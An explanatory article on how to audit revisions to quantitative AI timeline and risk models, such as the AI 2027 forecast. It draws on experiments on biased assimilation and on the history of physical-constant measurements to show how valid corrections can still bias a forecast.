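# Detecting one-directional revision when experts patch quantitative AI risk models

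## What a revision is and when a set of revisions runs one way

People who forecast advanced AI often put their reasoning into a quantitative model, which is a set of equations or a chain of probabilities that turns assumptions about chips, research and investment into a date, a duration or a risk. Writing the assumptions down lets other people dispute them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that only some of its numbers come from data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Authors revise their models when they find bugs, when critics object and when new AI systems come out, and each revision moves the answer. Sometimes nearly all the revisions move it the same way. That may mean the original model was badly off in one direction, but the same pattern can arise when it wasn't.

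### What the models take in and put out

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario of April 2025, has a model that takes as inputs projections of computing power and research staff, guesses about how much AI already speeds up its own development, and a trend in measured AI performance. Its main output is a trajectory of AI's ability to automate and speed up AI software research. The model also gives a distribution of dates for milestones on that trajectory, such as the "Automated Coder", an AI able to replace a company's whole coding staff. It produces this distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a value for every uncertain parameter, runs the model until the milestone arrives, records the date, and repeats the process with new draws.

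The performance trend tracks *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time people take to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. If h is the length at which the curve crosses 50% and β is the steepness of its fall, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty,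 and METR warns against reading it as the time an AI can work unattended. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Many of these models also need a single scale for measuring AI progress, and they use *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train AI multiplied by gains from better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally capable system with a third of the computation, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute. The size of the gain can depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an experiment in which replacing an older network design with a modern one multiplied efficiency by 6.3 at one scale and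 by 26 at a scale thirty times larger. Effective compute also requires a prior measure of capability, because someone has to decide when two systems are equally good.

A takeoff model estimates how fast AI will advance between two levels of capability. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends at AI that could do all of them. Its inputs include the gap in effective compute between the two levels (anywhere from one to nine orders of magnitude, most likely around four), the growth of investment once investors take AI seriously, and a parameter from economics for how much a few tasks that AI can't do would slow down the rest. The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones, and it estimates that AI will take roughly three years to get from the first level to the second.

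A risk-probability model combines the probabilities of several steps or routes into a probability of catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the existential risk from power-seeking AI is the familiar example of a model built from steps. Each step gets a probability conditional on the earlier ones having happened, and multiplying these gives the probability of catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical model with four steps at 50%, 80%, 40% and 50% gives 8%. Raising the third step to 60% increases the result to 12%. If a model has separate routes to catastrophe instead, the total is the probability that at least one of them occurs.

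### Corrections, changed judgements and new data

A revision, which forecasters often call a patch, is any change to a model's parameters, code, data or structure that changes its output. Revisions come in three types, and each needs a different kind of checking.

A *correction* fixes an error. On 3 March 2026, for example, METR fixed code that added a penalty term when fitting h and β. METR's method was to use the maximum-likelihood values, and the penalty produced slightly different ones. People can agree that the code was wrong whatever their views about the future of AI.

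A *changed judgement* replaces one defensible guess with another. *New data* are measurements that the previous version did not use, even if they already existed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains both. The group added new data, the time horizons for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, also cut the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which is a changed judgement because no measurement determines that figure.

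The types can overlap. Kokotajlo said he made the cut because Opus 4.6 had been so impressive, so a single AI system entered the forecast twice, as a data point and as grounds for a changed judgement. That isn't necessarily double counting, because using a system teaches things that a benchmark score leaves out, but listing both changes as "new evidence" would hide the overlap. The data can also contain revisions that somebody else made before the forecaster used them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a task suite that grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, changing the estimated human time for 26 of those. Forecasters who switched to version 1.1 adopted all these changes at once and got a faster trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues changed the instrument again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*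 (2026). The new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

When one announced change combines two types of revision, it is better to split it, because a sceptic could accept one without the other. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025 when it explained why its new model assumed a smaller speedup from AI in the years before full automation of coding. About half of the difference came from correcting a bug in how the old model filled in values between the present and the milestone. The other half came from a changed judgement, as the group now considers one of its earlier choices of method too optimistic.

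### How a revision gets a direction

The direction of a revision is the sign of its effect on one model output, measured by running the model with and without the revision while holding everything else fixed. If a revision moves the median date for the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2031, its signed effect is one year later. If it raises the probability of catastrophe from 8% to 12%, its signed effect is four percentage points riskier. The sign describes the change in the output, not the change in the parameter, because raising different parameters can move the same output in opposite directions. For example, raising the time horizon that the milestone requires makes the date later, while raising the growth rate of computing power makes it earlier.

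Naming the output in advance matters because one change can move different outputs in opposite directions. When Kokotajlo adjusted his model's results to reach a personal forecast in December 2025, he kept the median and widened the distribution on both sides, which moved the 10th percentile earlier and the 90th later. Later milestones are also not necessarily safer. Kokotajlo has suggested that if they come late, takeoff might be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

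A set of revisions is one-directional when the signed effects mostly share a direction, whatever the cause. The December 2025 model is about as pure a case as one could ask for. With median parameters, the closest comparable version of the AI 2027 model had put a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down as follows:

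| Change | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates, mostly about the time-horizon trend | about 1 year later |
| Smaller effect from AI automating its own research | about 2 years later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments' need for computing power, previously left out | about 1 year later |

The direction reversed about three months later. All the main changes in the April 2026 update made the dates earlier, and Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, made changes in both directions. Early results on AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, pointed to faster progress. A more realistic treatment of training runs made takeoff slower, and a code fix removed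 an approximation that would have made dates come out too early. So whether this group's record runs one way depends on where the set begins and ends, and an auditor who picks those boundaries after seeing which way the revisions went can get almost any answer.

### Three explanations

The plainest explanation of a one-directional record is that the model erred that way. Mistakes in a model need not scatter evenly, since someone who overlooks one source of delay may well overlook others. The AI 2027 model took no proper account of diminishing returns to software research: it implied that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. It also left out the computing power that experiments use up. Both omissions made the dates too early, so repairing them could only make the dates later. A model can lean towards late dates just as easily,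 and Bio Anchors, a 2020 timeline model, now looks too slow to Astral Codex Ten in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Revisions can also run one way because forecasters received new evidence. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she judged her forecasts much too conservative. A larger surprise came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of a speedup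 that large by November at under 4%. Any sensible forecaster would revise after a result like that, but how far to revise is a hard judgement here because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that people are updating too quickly, because the assessment concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else.

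The remaining explanation is *selective scrutiny*, which means looking harder for errors whose correction would move the result one way than for errors whose correction would move it the other. Astral Codex Ten raised this worry about both Bio Anchors and Davidson's model. When a model has dozens of uncertain parameters and gives an absurd answer, the modeller keeps going back over the estimates until the answer looks sane, which in practice means close to what people already believed. The blog adds that this "doesn't have to be a conscious, sinister process". In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that subconscious bias might have affected their own parameters, although they had done their best not to look at results while choosing them. They also reported that one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of his.

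These explanations can all hold at once, and the December 2025 changes may be an example. The bug was real, and about 0.6 years of the delay came from new measurements showing that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied. But the group mentioned in passing that it was not counting Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at the 50% level, which would have moved the forecast earlier. The revision also followed titotal's long public attack on the old model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, so people had certainly been looking for faults. None of this shows that the search was lopsided, but it does show why the five-year total isn't enough to determine whether it was.

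Suppose reviewers make ten corrections to a timeline model, and eight of them move the date later. Perhaps the model had sixteen errors that made the date too early and four that made it too late, and the reviewers searched evenly and found half of each. Or perhaps it had ten of each, and they found eight that made the date too early and two that made it too late. Either way, the list of corrections is the same. If the ten revisions were responses to new data instead, eight might point the same way only because of what happened in the world that year. A lopsided record alone therefore proves none of the three explanations. A balanced record doesn't prove an even search either, because an uneven search through a model with uneven errors can find five of each.

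### Why the direction matters to a reader

Selective scrutiny can bias a forecast even when every correction is valid, because the errors nobody looked for stay in the model. Most people who use a forecast take the newest version, reasonably assuming that a model with fewer known errors is better, so they adopt this bias too. It can affect important decisions. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their November forecast that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. A bias towards later dates would have encouraged people to wait.

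The bias can also spread from one model to another. Davidson built on Bio Anchors and got a date of 2043. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, then moved her estimate up to 2040, partly because of Davidson's work. Astral Codex Ten noticed that Davidson's date was now later than Cotra's, although his model was supposed to shorten her timeline, and half-jokingly suggested finding a new consideration to bring his date down to the mid-2030s. Newspapers pass on even less of the reasoning. After the December 2025 revision, *The Guardian* ran a headline about an expert delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction", and the group complained of substantial errors in the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

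An audit of a model's revisions starts with a record of every proposed change, including those the authors rejected, with its source, type and signed effect. The auditor then tests whether the revisions lean in one direction more than chance would produce. If they do, the auditor looks for evidence that separates the three explanations. Next, the auditor varies every parameter in both directions to find numbers that nobody had questioned, and checks the model's structure for missing steps and routes. Designing the next review comes last because it should focus on what the audit found nobody had examined.

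## How valid corrections can bias a model

Suppose a timeline model contains twenty errors, each of which shifts its date by three months. Ten make the date too early and ten make it too late, so they cancel, and the model happens to give the right date. Reviewers who suspect that the date is too early then find eight of the errors that made it too early and two that made it too late. They fix all ten correctly. Eight of the fixes move the date 24 months later, and the other two move it 6 months earlier. The model now has half as many errors, but its date is 18 months too late.

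The bias comes from the ten errors still in the model, of which eight make the date too late and two make it too early. Rechecking the ten corrections would not reveal this bias, because each correction is valid.

### A formula for the leftover bias

Let E be the combined size of the errors that make the date too early, and L the combined size of those that make it too late. Let d_E and d_L be the detection rates, meaning the share of each that reviewers find and fix. Before the review the model is off by L − E, where a positive number means too late. After the review it is off by

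(1 − d_L) × L − (1 − d_E) × E

If E and L both equal S, this reduces to S × (d_E − d_L). In the example, S is 30 months and the rates are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 18 months. The formula assumes that errors add. If a model multiplies its parameters, the same reasoning applies to their logarithms.

When the two rates are equal, the remaining bias is the original bias multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers missed. Finding half the errors in each direction therefore halves the bias, whichever direction it runs. But finding more errors does not necessarily reduce the bias. If the reviewers in the example also found the last two errors that made the date too early, the model's date would be 24 months too late instead of 18.

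The same ten corrections could also have come from a search equally likely to find either kind of error, in a model with sixteen errors that made the date too early and four that made it too late. That model's date is 36 months too early before the corrections and 18 months too early after them, so it should move another 18 months later, while the date in the first example should move 18 months earlier. Only the detection rates distinguish the two cases. Nobody knows those rates for a real model, but the share of planted errors that reviewers find gives an estimate.

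Something like the first example may have happened to Albert Einstein. In 1915 he and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02, with an error of 0.10. The right value is about 2. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, reports the historian Peter Galison's guess that they fixed the faults in their apparatus that raised the result and left alone those that lowered it. This is speculation, because no record exists of faults they never looked for. But the American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3 around the same time. After hearing of the Einstein–de Haas result, he repeated his work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

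### Stopping when the answer looks right

Reviewers can bias a model without favouring either kind of error. In the earlier model with ten errors each way, reviewers might find errors in random order and fix each one they find. Suppose they expect a date six months later than the model's current one, and stop as soon as the output reaches it. By a standard result about random walks, they have a 68% chance of reaching that date before they run out of errors. If they reach it, the model they leave is six months too late. In about a quarter of all cases, they stop after only two corrections. A team that expected a date six months earlier would have the same chance of leaving the model six months too early.

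This kind of bias is hard to see in a list of corrections. When the reviewers stop, the corrections that moved the date later outnumber those that moved it earlier by exactly two, so the list might contain six later corrections and four earlier ones. To notice the problem, an auditor would need to know why the reviewers stopped when they did.

The physicist Raymond Birge, who spent decades compiling the best values of physical constants, described in 1957 how he thought experimenters often worked. A new apparatus has many faults and at first gives results far from the accepted value. The experimenter tracks down faults until the result comes close. "Then he stops!" (quoted in Isaac, *Escape from Zanzibar*). The modeller whom Astral Codex Ten described does the same with parameters, going back over the estimates until the answer looks sane.

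Nichols and Hull made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, and their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later reanalysed the data and found that the pair had used a wrong value for a physical constant, taken some logarithms to the wrong base and made several mistakes with units. With those errors fixed, the result disagreed with theory by 10%. Jeng thinks it reasonable to suppose that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had worsened the agreement instead of improving it.

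### Many small judgements shaded the same way

Judgement calls are harder for reviewers to check than corrections, because each one has a range of defensible values. A modeller who wants a higher answer can choose a slightly higher value each time and stay within those ranges. If ten factors multiply together and the modeller sets each of them 10% too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If that product is the effective compute that a milestone requires, and effective compute triples every year, the forecast date will be about ten months too late. If the modeller had instead multiplied or divided each factor by 1.1 at random, the product would typically be off by only about a third.

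The effect on a chain of probabilities is similar. In the earlier four-step example, raising every probability by a tenth, to 55%, 88%, 44% and 55%, increases the risk of catastrophe from 8% to nearly 12%. A review that takes the steps one at a time will probably accept all four changes, because few reviewers would argue about 55% against 50%.

Shading can also hide a fault in a model's structure. Isaac Newton calculated the speed of sound on the assumption that air stays at a constant temperature as a sound wave compresses it. That assumption is wrong and should have made his answer 15% too low. According to Jeng, he added corrections for the space that air particles take up and for water vapour in the air, based on quantities he could not have known, and got within 0.1% of the measured speed. These corrections hid the 15% gap, which was a sign that the theory lacked something. Other scientists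 were not fooled, but more than a century passed before Laplace accounted for the heating of compressed air.

### Experiments on how people judge evidence

Psychologists have studied whether people check evidence unevenly. The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents, and gave each student two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which design went with which finding, so the same method supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others.

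After reading about the methods and some criticisms of them, the students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. This is *biased assimilation*, in which people accept evidence that agrees with them more or less at face value and look for flaws in the rest.

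Later studies have supported the finding. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. Supporters rated the study that agreed with their view 3.2 points higher than the one that didn't, compared with 3.1 in the original. Among opponents, the gap was 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 in the original. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation across four studies.

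A second, more famous claim from the 1979 experiment has held up less well. Students on both sides reported that the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. Guess and Coppock note that no replication has found this by measuring attitudes before and after, rather than asking people how much they had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization occurs but is infrequent. These findings don't remove the concern about the reviewers in the twenty-error example, because people can be willing to update on evidence and still apply a stricter standard to half of it.

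Edwards and Smith (1996) measured effort more directly than ratings do, and found that people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs and also judged them weaker. Peter Ditto and David Lopez had studied when people stop examining evidence in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of mostly unflattering information, and could stop once they had made up their minds. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good, while people who disliked him stopped after a few. In another experiment, participants tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant an enzyme deficiency. Those who thought they had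 the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test again. This experiment is a little ambiguous, since healthy students had reason to find a bad result surprising as well as unwelcome.

Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiments are the most relevant here because they tested people with scientific training rather than undergraduates. In the first, 297 advanced science students judged research reports that agreed or disagreed with what they believed. The second used practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated a report's quality higher when they agreed with its findings. The effect was larger for broad verdicts, such as overall methodological quality, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*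 found the same tendency in 94 people, who stated their belief about a study's outcome before reading the report and thought better of its methods when the results matched that belief.

Even clerical mistakes can be biased. Jeng reports that Robert Rosenthal compared hand-recorded data with mechanical records in 21 psychology studies, covering about 140,000 observations by more than 300 observers. About two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, whereas unbiased errors would have split evenly.

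### What happened to the physical constants

Physics offers a longer test, because scientists measured the same quantities for decades and the right answers are now known. The usual example is the charge of the electron, which Robert Millikan measured with falling oil drops. His value was about 0.6% too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) said that each later measurement came out a little higher than the last, until they settled at the correct number. He said that physicists who got a value well above Millikan's looked for a reason it was wrong, and when they got a value closer to his, "they didn't look so hard".

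The published values do not fit the story very well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the ones its author could find. This selection is in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and the modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
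| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 |

The values jump between 1928 and 1931, and Bearden's first one is already slightly too high. A change of method can't explain the jump, because all the values from those years came from X-rays. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains that the newer method derived the charge indirectly, from X-ray measurements of crystals, and that physicists later traced its disagreement with Millikan to a subtle mistake one of his students made in measuring viscosity. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) repeats Feynman's account and lists only three later measurements, from 1928, 1929 and 1931, which climb step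 by step, but that pattern disappears when the list is extended to 1936.

Feynman may still have been right about how people behaved. Wadlund used a completely different method and got almost exactly Millikan's figure, which was below the true value by more than four times Wadlund's stated error. That is suspicious, but it is only one measurement, and we can't tell from published values how hard anyone looked for mistakes.

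The speed of light is a better example. Isaac lists four measurements from 1935 to 1941 that all fell between 299,771 and 299,776 kilometres per second, about 17 below the value accepted today. In 1942 Birge recommended 299,776, give or take 4, and he had suggested the same figure in 1934. In 1957 he noted that eight results from six investigators, using four different methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors should have allowed. It was hard to believe that all four methods had faults of the same size and direction. Birge's own judgement had also contributed. He got a small error for the 1935 measurement by separating its data into good and bad observations. If he had used the spread of all the data, today's value would have been only about 1.3 standard deviations away.

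Engineers helped to end the clustering. British crews used radar to guide bombers in the Second World War. The system's engineers found that the official speed of light produced systematic errors, which mostly went away when they used a higher value. Carl Aslakson, an American surveyor, found the same problem when he compared radar distances with distances measured on the ground. After checking his equipment and calculations, he worked out the speed that would make the distances agree, which was 299,792.4 km/s. The ground measurements gave him a check that didn't depend on what other physicists expected.

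In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) looked for such patterns across many constants. They counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that this happened between about 10% and 40% of the time, whereas accurate error bars would have produced 2%. This shows overconfidence, which is not quite the same as bias towards an expected answer. Clearer evidence of that bias comes from measurements of a ratio between two versions of the ohm, which experimenters knew should equal one if their calibrations were correct. According to Jeng, the results clustered so tightly around one that the probability of this, given the stated errors, was 1 in 200.

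The measured value of a constant can drift because researchers find real errors, not only because they scrutinize results selectively. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes the speed-of-light episode largely to peer pressure, but it attributes changes in the measured value of Hubble's constant, which describes the expansion of the universe, mostly to the discovery of real systematic errors.

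### When it is reasonable to check surprising results harder

Modellers can fairly reply that surprising results are more likely to be wrong. Suppose one model in ten has a serious bug, and that 5% of sound models and 50% of buggy ones give a surprising date. Then 53% of surprising dates come from buggy models, compared with under 6% of unsurprising ones. A reviewer with limited hours should spend them on the surprising dates. Koehler himself noted that a Bayesian analysis might justify the scientists in his experiments, since a study that contradicts well-supported beliefs probably has something wrong with it.

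The reply even justifies searching harder for errors in one direction. If a date is surprisingly early, errors that make it too early are more likely than errors that make it too late. In the model with sixteen errors of the first kind and four of the second, reviewers who find fourteen and two leave two of each, and the date comes out exactly right. If they had found half of each, the date would still have been 18 months too early. So a lopsided search can work better than an even one if the reviewers are right about which kind of error is more common, but if the model has ten errors of each kind, the same well-meant search makes the date wrong.

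The defence therefore depends on the reviewers' expectations being better founded than the model's output. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that weather forecasters give reliable probabilities because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn how each turned out. In other fields, when people give ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth typically falls outside them 20% to 45% of the time. Forecasters of advanced AI have much less chance to learn from outcomes than meteorologists do, because a milestone such as the Automated Coder arrives only once. Their recent short-range forecasts also give little reason for confidence, since Lifland and colleagues' model had assigned a low probability to the AI speedup that they calculated in November 2026.

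Expectations are also weaker evidence when they come from earlier results that went through the same filter. An experimenter in 1940 could have cited several measurements in support of the accepted speed of light, but their agreement was partly a product of that filter. Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts have a milder version of this problem, because each drew on the other. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, warned in 1980 that a result can lie five standard deviations from the average of all previous experiments "and still be right".

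Reviewers should also separate unexpected results from unwelcome ones. Kunda (1990) distinguishes reasoning meant to reach an accurate conclusion from reasoning meant to reach a particular one. The Bayesian argument applies only to the first kind, because disliking a date is not evidence that the model has a bug. A forecaster may find it hard to tell whether surprise or dislike prompted a second look. This is one reason physicists use blind analysis, in which they finish their corrections before they see the result.

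Even a sound expectation can be counted twice. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2040 and builds a model to get a separate estimate, which comes out at 2030. With equal weight on each, the combined forecast should be 2035. If the forecaster instead looks for errors until the model gives 2038, and then averages, the combined forecast is 2039. Each correction may be valid, but the forecaster has used the belief in 2040 to choose which errors to fix and again in the average, so the model shifts the forecast by one year instead of five.

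## Recording each revision and its effect

An audit needs a *revision record* with one row for every proposed change, adopted or not. Each row gives the change's source, type and signed effect, what it alters in the model, and what became of it. The AI 2027 timelines model is good to practise on because its authors published the code, measured the effects of many changes separately and answered their main critic point by point.

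### How the AI 2027 model reaches a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents of this AI as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer. The model has two variants. Time-horizon extension extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do until the tasks are long enough for a superhuman coder. Benchmarks and gaps starts with an estimate of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for difficulties the test leaves out, such as large codebases. Most of the later argument was about time-horizon extension.

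That variant starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of working time, though his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years is about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. He gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. With these median values, the exponential path takes 73 months and the superexponential path takes 37. Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds another four months, for totals of 77 and 41.

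These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model shortens them because AI speeds up software research, by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Software accounts for half of progress, and AI does not speed up the other half, which comes from computing power. The model then subtracts about a month because companies have better systems in-house than the public has seen. A hand calculation puts the superhuman coder around the end of 2026 on the superexponential path and in mid-2028 on the exponential one. Lifland's median from the full simulation was August 2027.

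### Where to look for revisions

Published critiques are the obvious place to start. In June 2025 the physicist titotal objected to the model's growth curves, its poor fit to past data, its use of RE-Bench and its presentation. The authors had asked for criticism, and AI Futures Project's *About Us* offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the group's mind about an important forecast. The payment for an error was the same whichever direction the error had skewed the forecast. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

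In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that Johnson had pointed out problems before titotal did but hadn't written a big post about them. A May 2025 changelog in an appendix to the forecast lists seven changes that Johnson suggested or inspired but did not necessarily endorse. Together they moved the median of the time-horizon variant from August 2027 to February 2029.

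*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the AI Futures Project's verdicts on titotal's points. The largest correction from titotal, a bug fix, moved the median nine months later. All the fixes together, including a few small ones the group thought of itself, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The May changes had already accounted for 18 of the 27 months, so an auditor who read only titotal's critique and the headlines about it would have wrongly credited titotal with most of the shift.

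The authors kept the April and May versions of the code in separate folders, so anyone can compare them. They have also edited the forecast's web page since publication, marking most edits with dated notes. A copy on the Alignment Forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, has a summary without those notes, so comparing it with the current page can help reveal edits. In a December 2025 note, they acknowledge a mistake in how Lifland estimated the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast. His median was 6.9 months, but correct reasoning would have given 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another, so this error, too, had made the date too early. The note does not state how much the final date would change.

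An auditor should also search for proposed revisions in the less popular direction. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* argues for later dates, but it mentions that Peter Wildeford and Scott Alexander wanted to speed the trend up, partly because of OpenAI's o3 model. The record needs rows for their proposals as well as for titotal's.

### What belongs in one row

Each row should record the smallest change that someone could accept without the others and still have a model that runs. Johnson's largest contribution, a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, changed how the model handles labour, how labour combines with computing power, and how research effort turns into progress. These equations depend on one another, so they belong in one row.

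Complaints need the same treatment. titotal objected that the model implied implausible research speeds in the past and that its superexponential curve fitted past time horizons badly. Both problems came largely from one bug. The model interpolates between speedups of 1.1 and 8.5, and Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, that gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code interpolated the whole number instead, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Since only half of progress comes from software, the model had progress running at about 2.0 times the 2024 pace at that point instead of 1.4 times.

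Fixing the bug resolved most of both complaints. Logging them as separate corrections would count one programming mistake two or three times, and the copies would enter a statistical test as independent evidence that revisions lean in one direction. A simple check is to make one change and see whether the other complaint remains. Rows that pass this check can still share a source. Johnson's seven changes are different pieces of code, but they came from one person's reading of the model, so the record should let a later analyst group them.

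Fixing the bug was a correction. Lifland's account of what he intended is evidence that the code was wrong, and so is the formula's output. The authors defined the speedup relative to using no AI, so a value below 1 would mean that early AI tools had slowed research down, and the faulty formula gives such values when run backwards in time. By contrast, the weight on superexponential growth is a judgement, however strongly either side feels about it. If an auditor is unsure of a row's type, it is safer to record both candidates and the reason for the doubt than to rely on the authors' label.

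The record also includes rejected proposals, each with the reason for rejection and the direction it would have moved the output. Without them, readers can't tell whether critics only raised problems that pushed the output one way or the authors only accepted problems that did. In this case, the authors accepted titotal's bug report, which made the date later, and rejected titotal's argument for giving less weight to superexponential growth, which would also have made it later. They agreed that they could have included some uncertainty in the starting time horizon, but doubted that this would change much and weren't convinced that it was better in principle. The record lists that proposal as "not adopted, small effect expected" because the small effect is their expectation rather than a measured result.

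Revisions with no effect also need rows. Updating the growth of the research workforce didn't change the median of the time-horizon variant, but delayed the other variant's median by four months. This is likely because the time-horizon runs tend to finish sooner, and slower growth in later years can't delay runs that have already finished.

Some changes have no effect because the authors don't follow them through. The original write-up argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported superexponential growth. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays are evidence against it, since they bring release dates closer together and make progress look faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument but didn't lower the 45% figure it had helped to support. A record that listed only changes to the output would omit this revision.

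### Measuring the signed effect

To measure the size and direction of each revision's effect, the auditor freezes one version of the model as the baseline, reruns it with each revision alone and subtracts the baseline median from the new one. Saving the whole distribution is also worthwhile. A final run with every adopted revision gives the combined effect. The separate effects may not add up to the combined effect, partly because one revision's effect can depend on which others are already in place.

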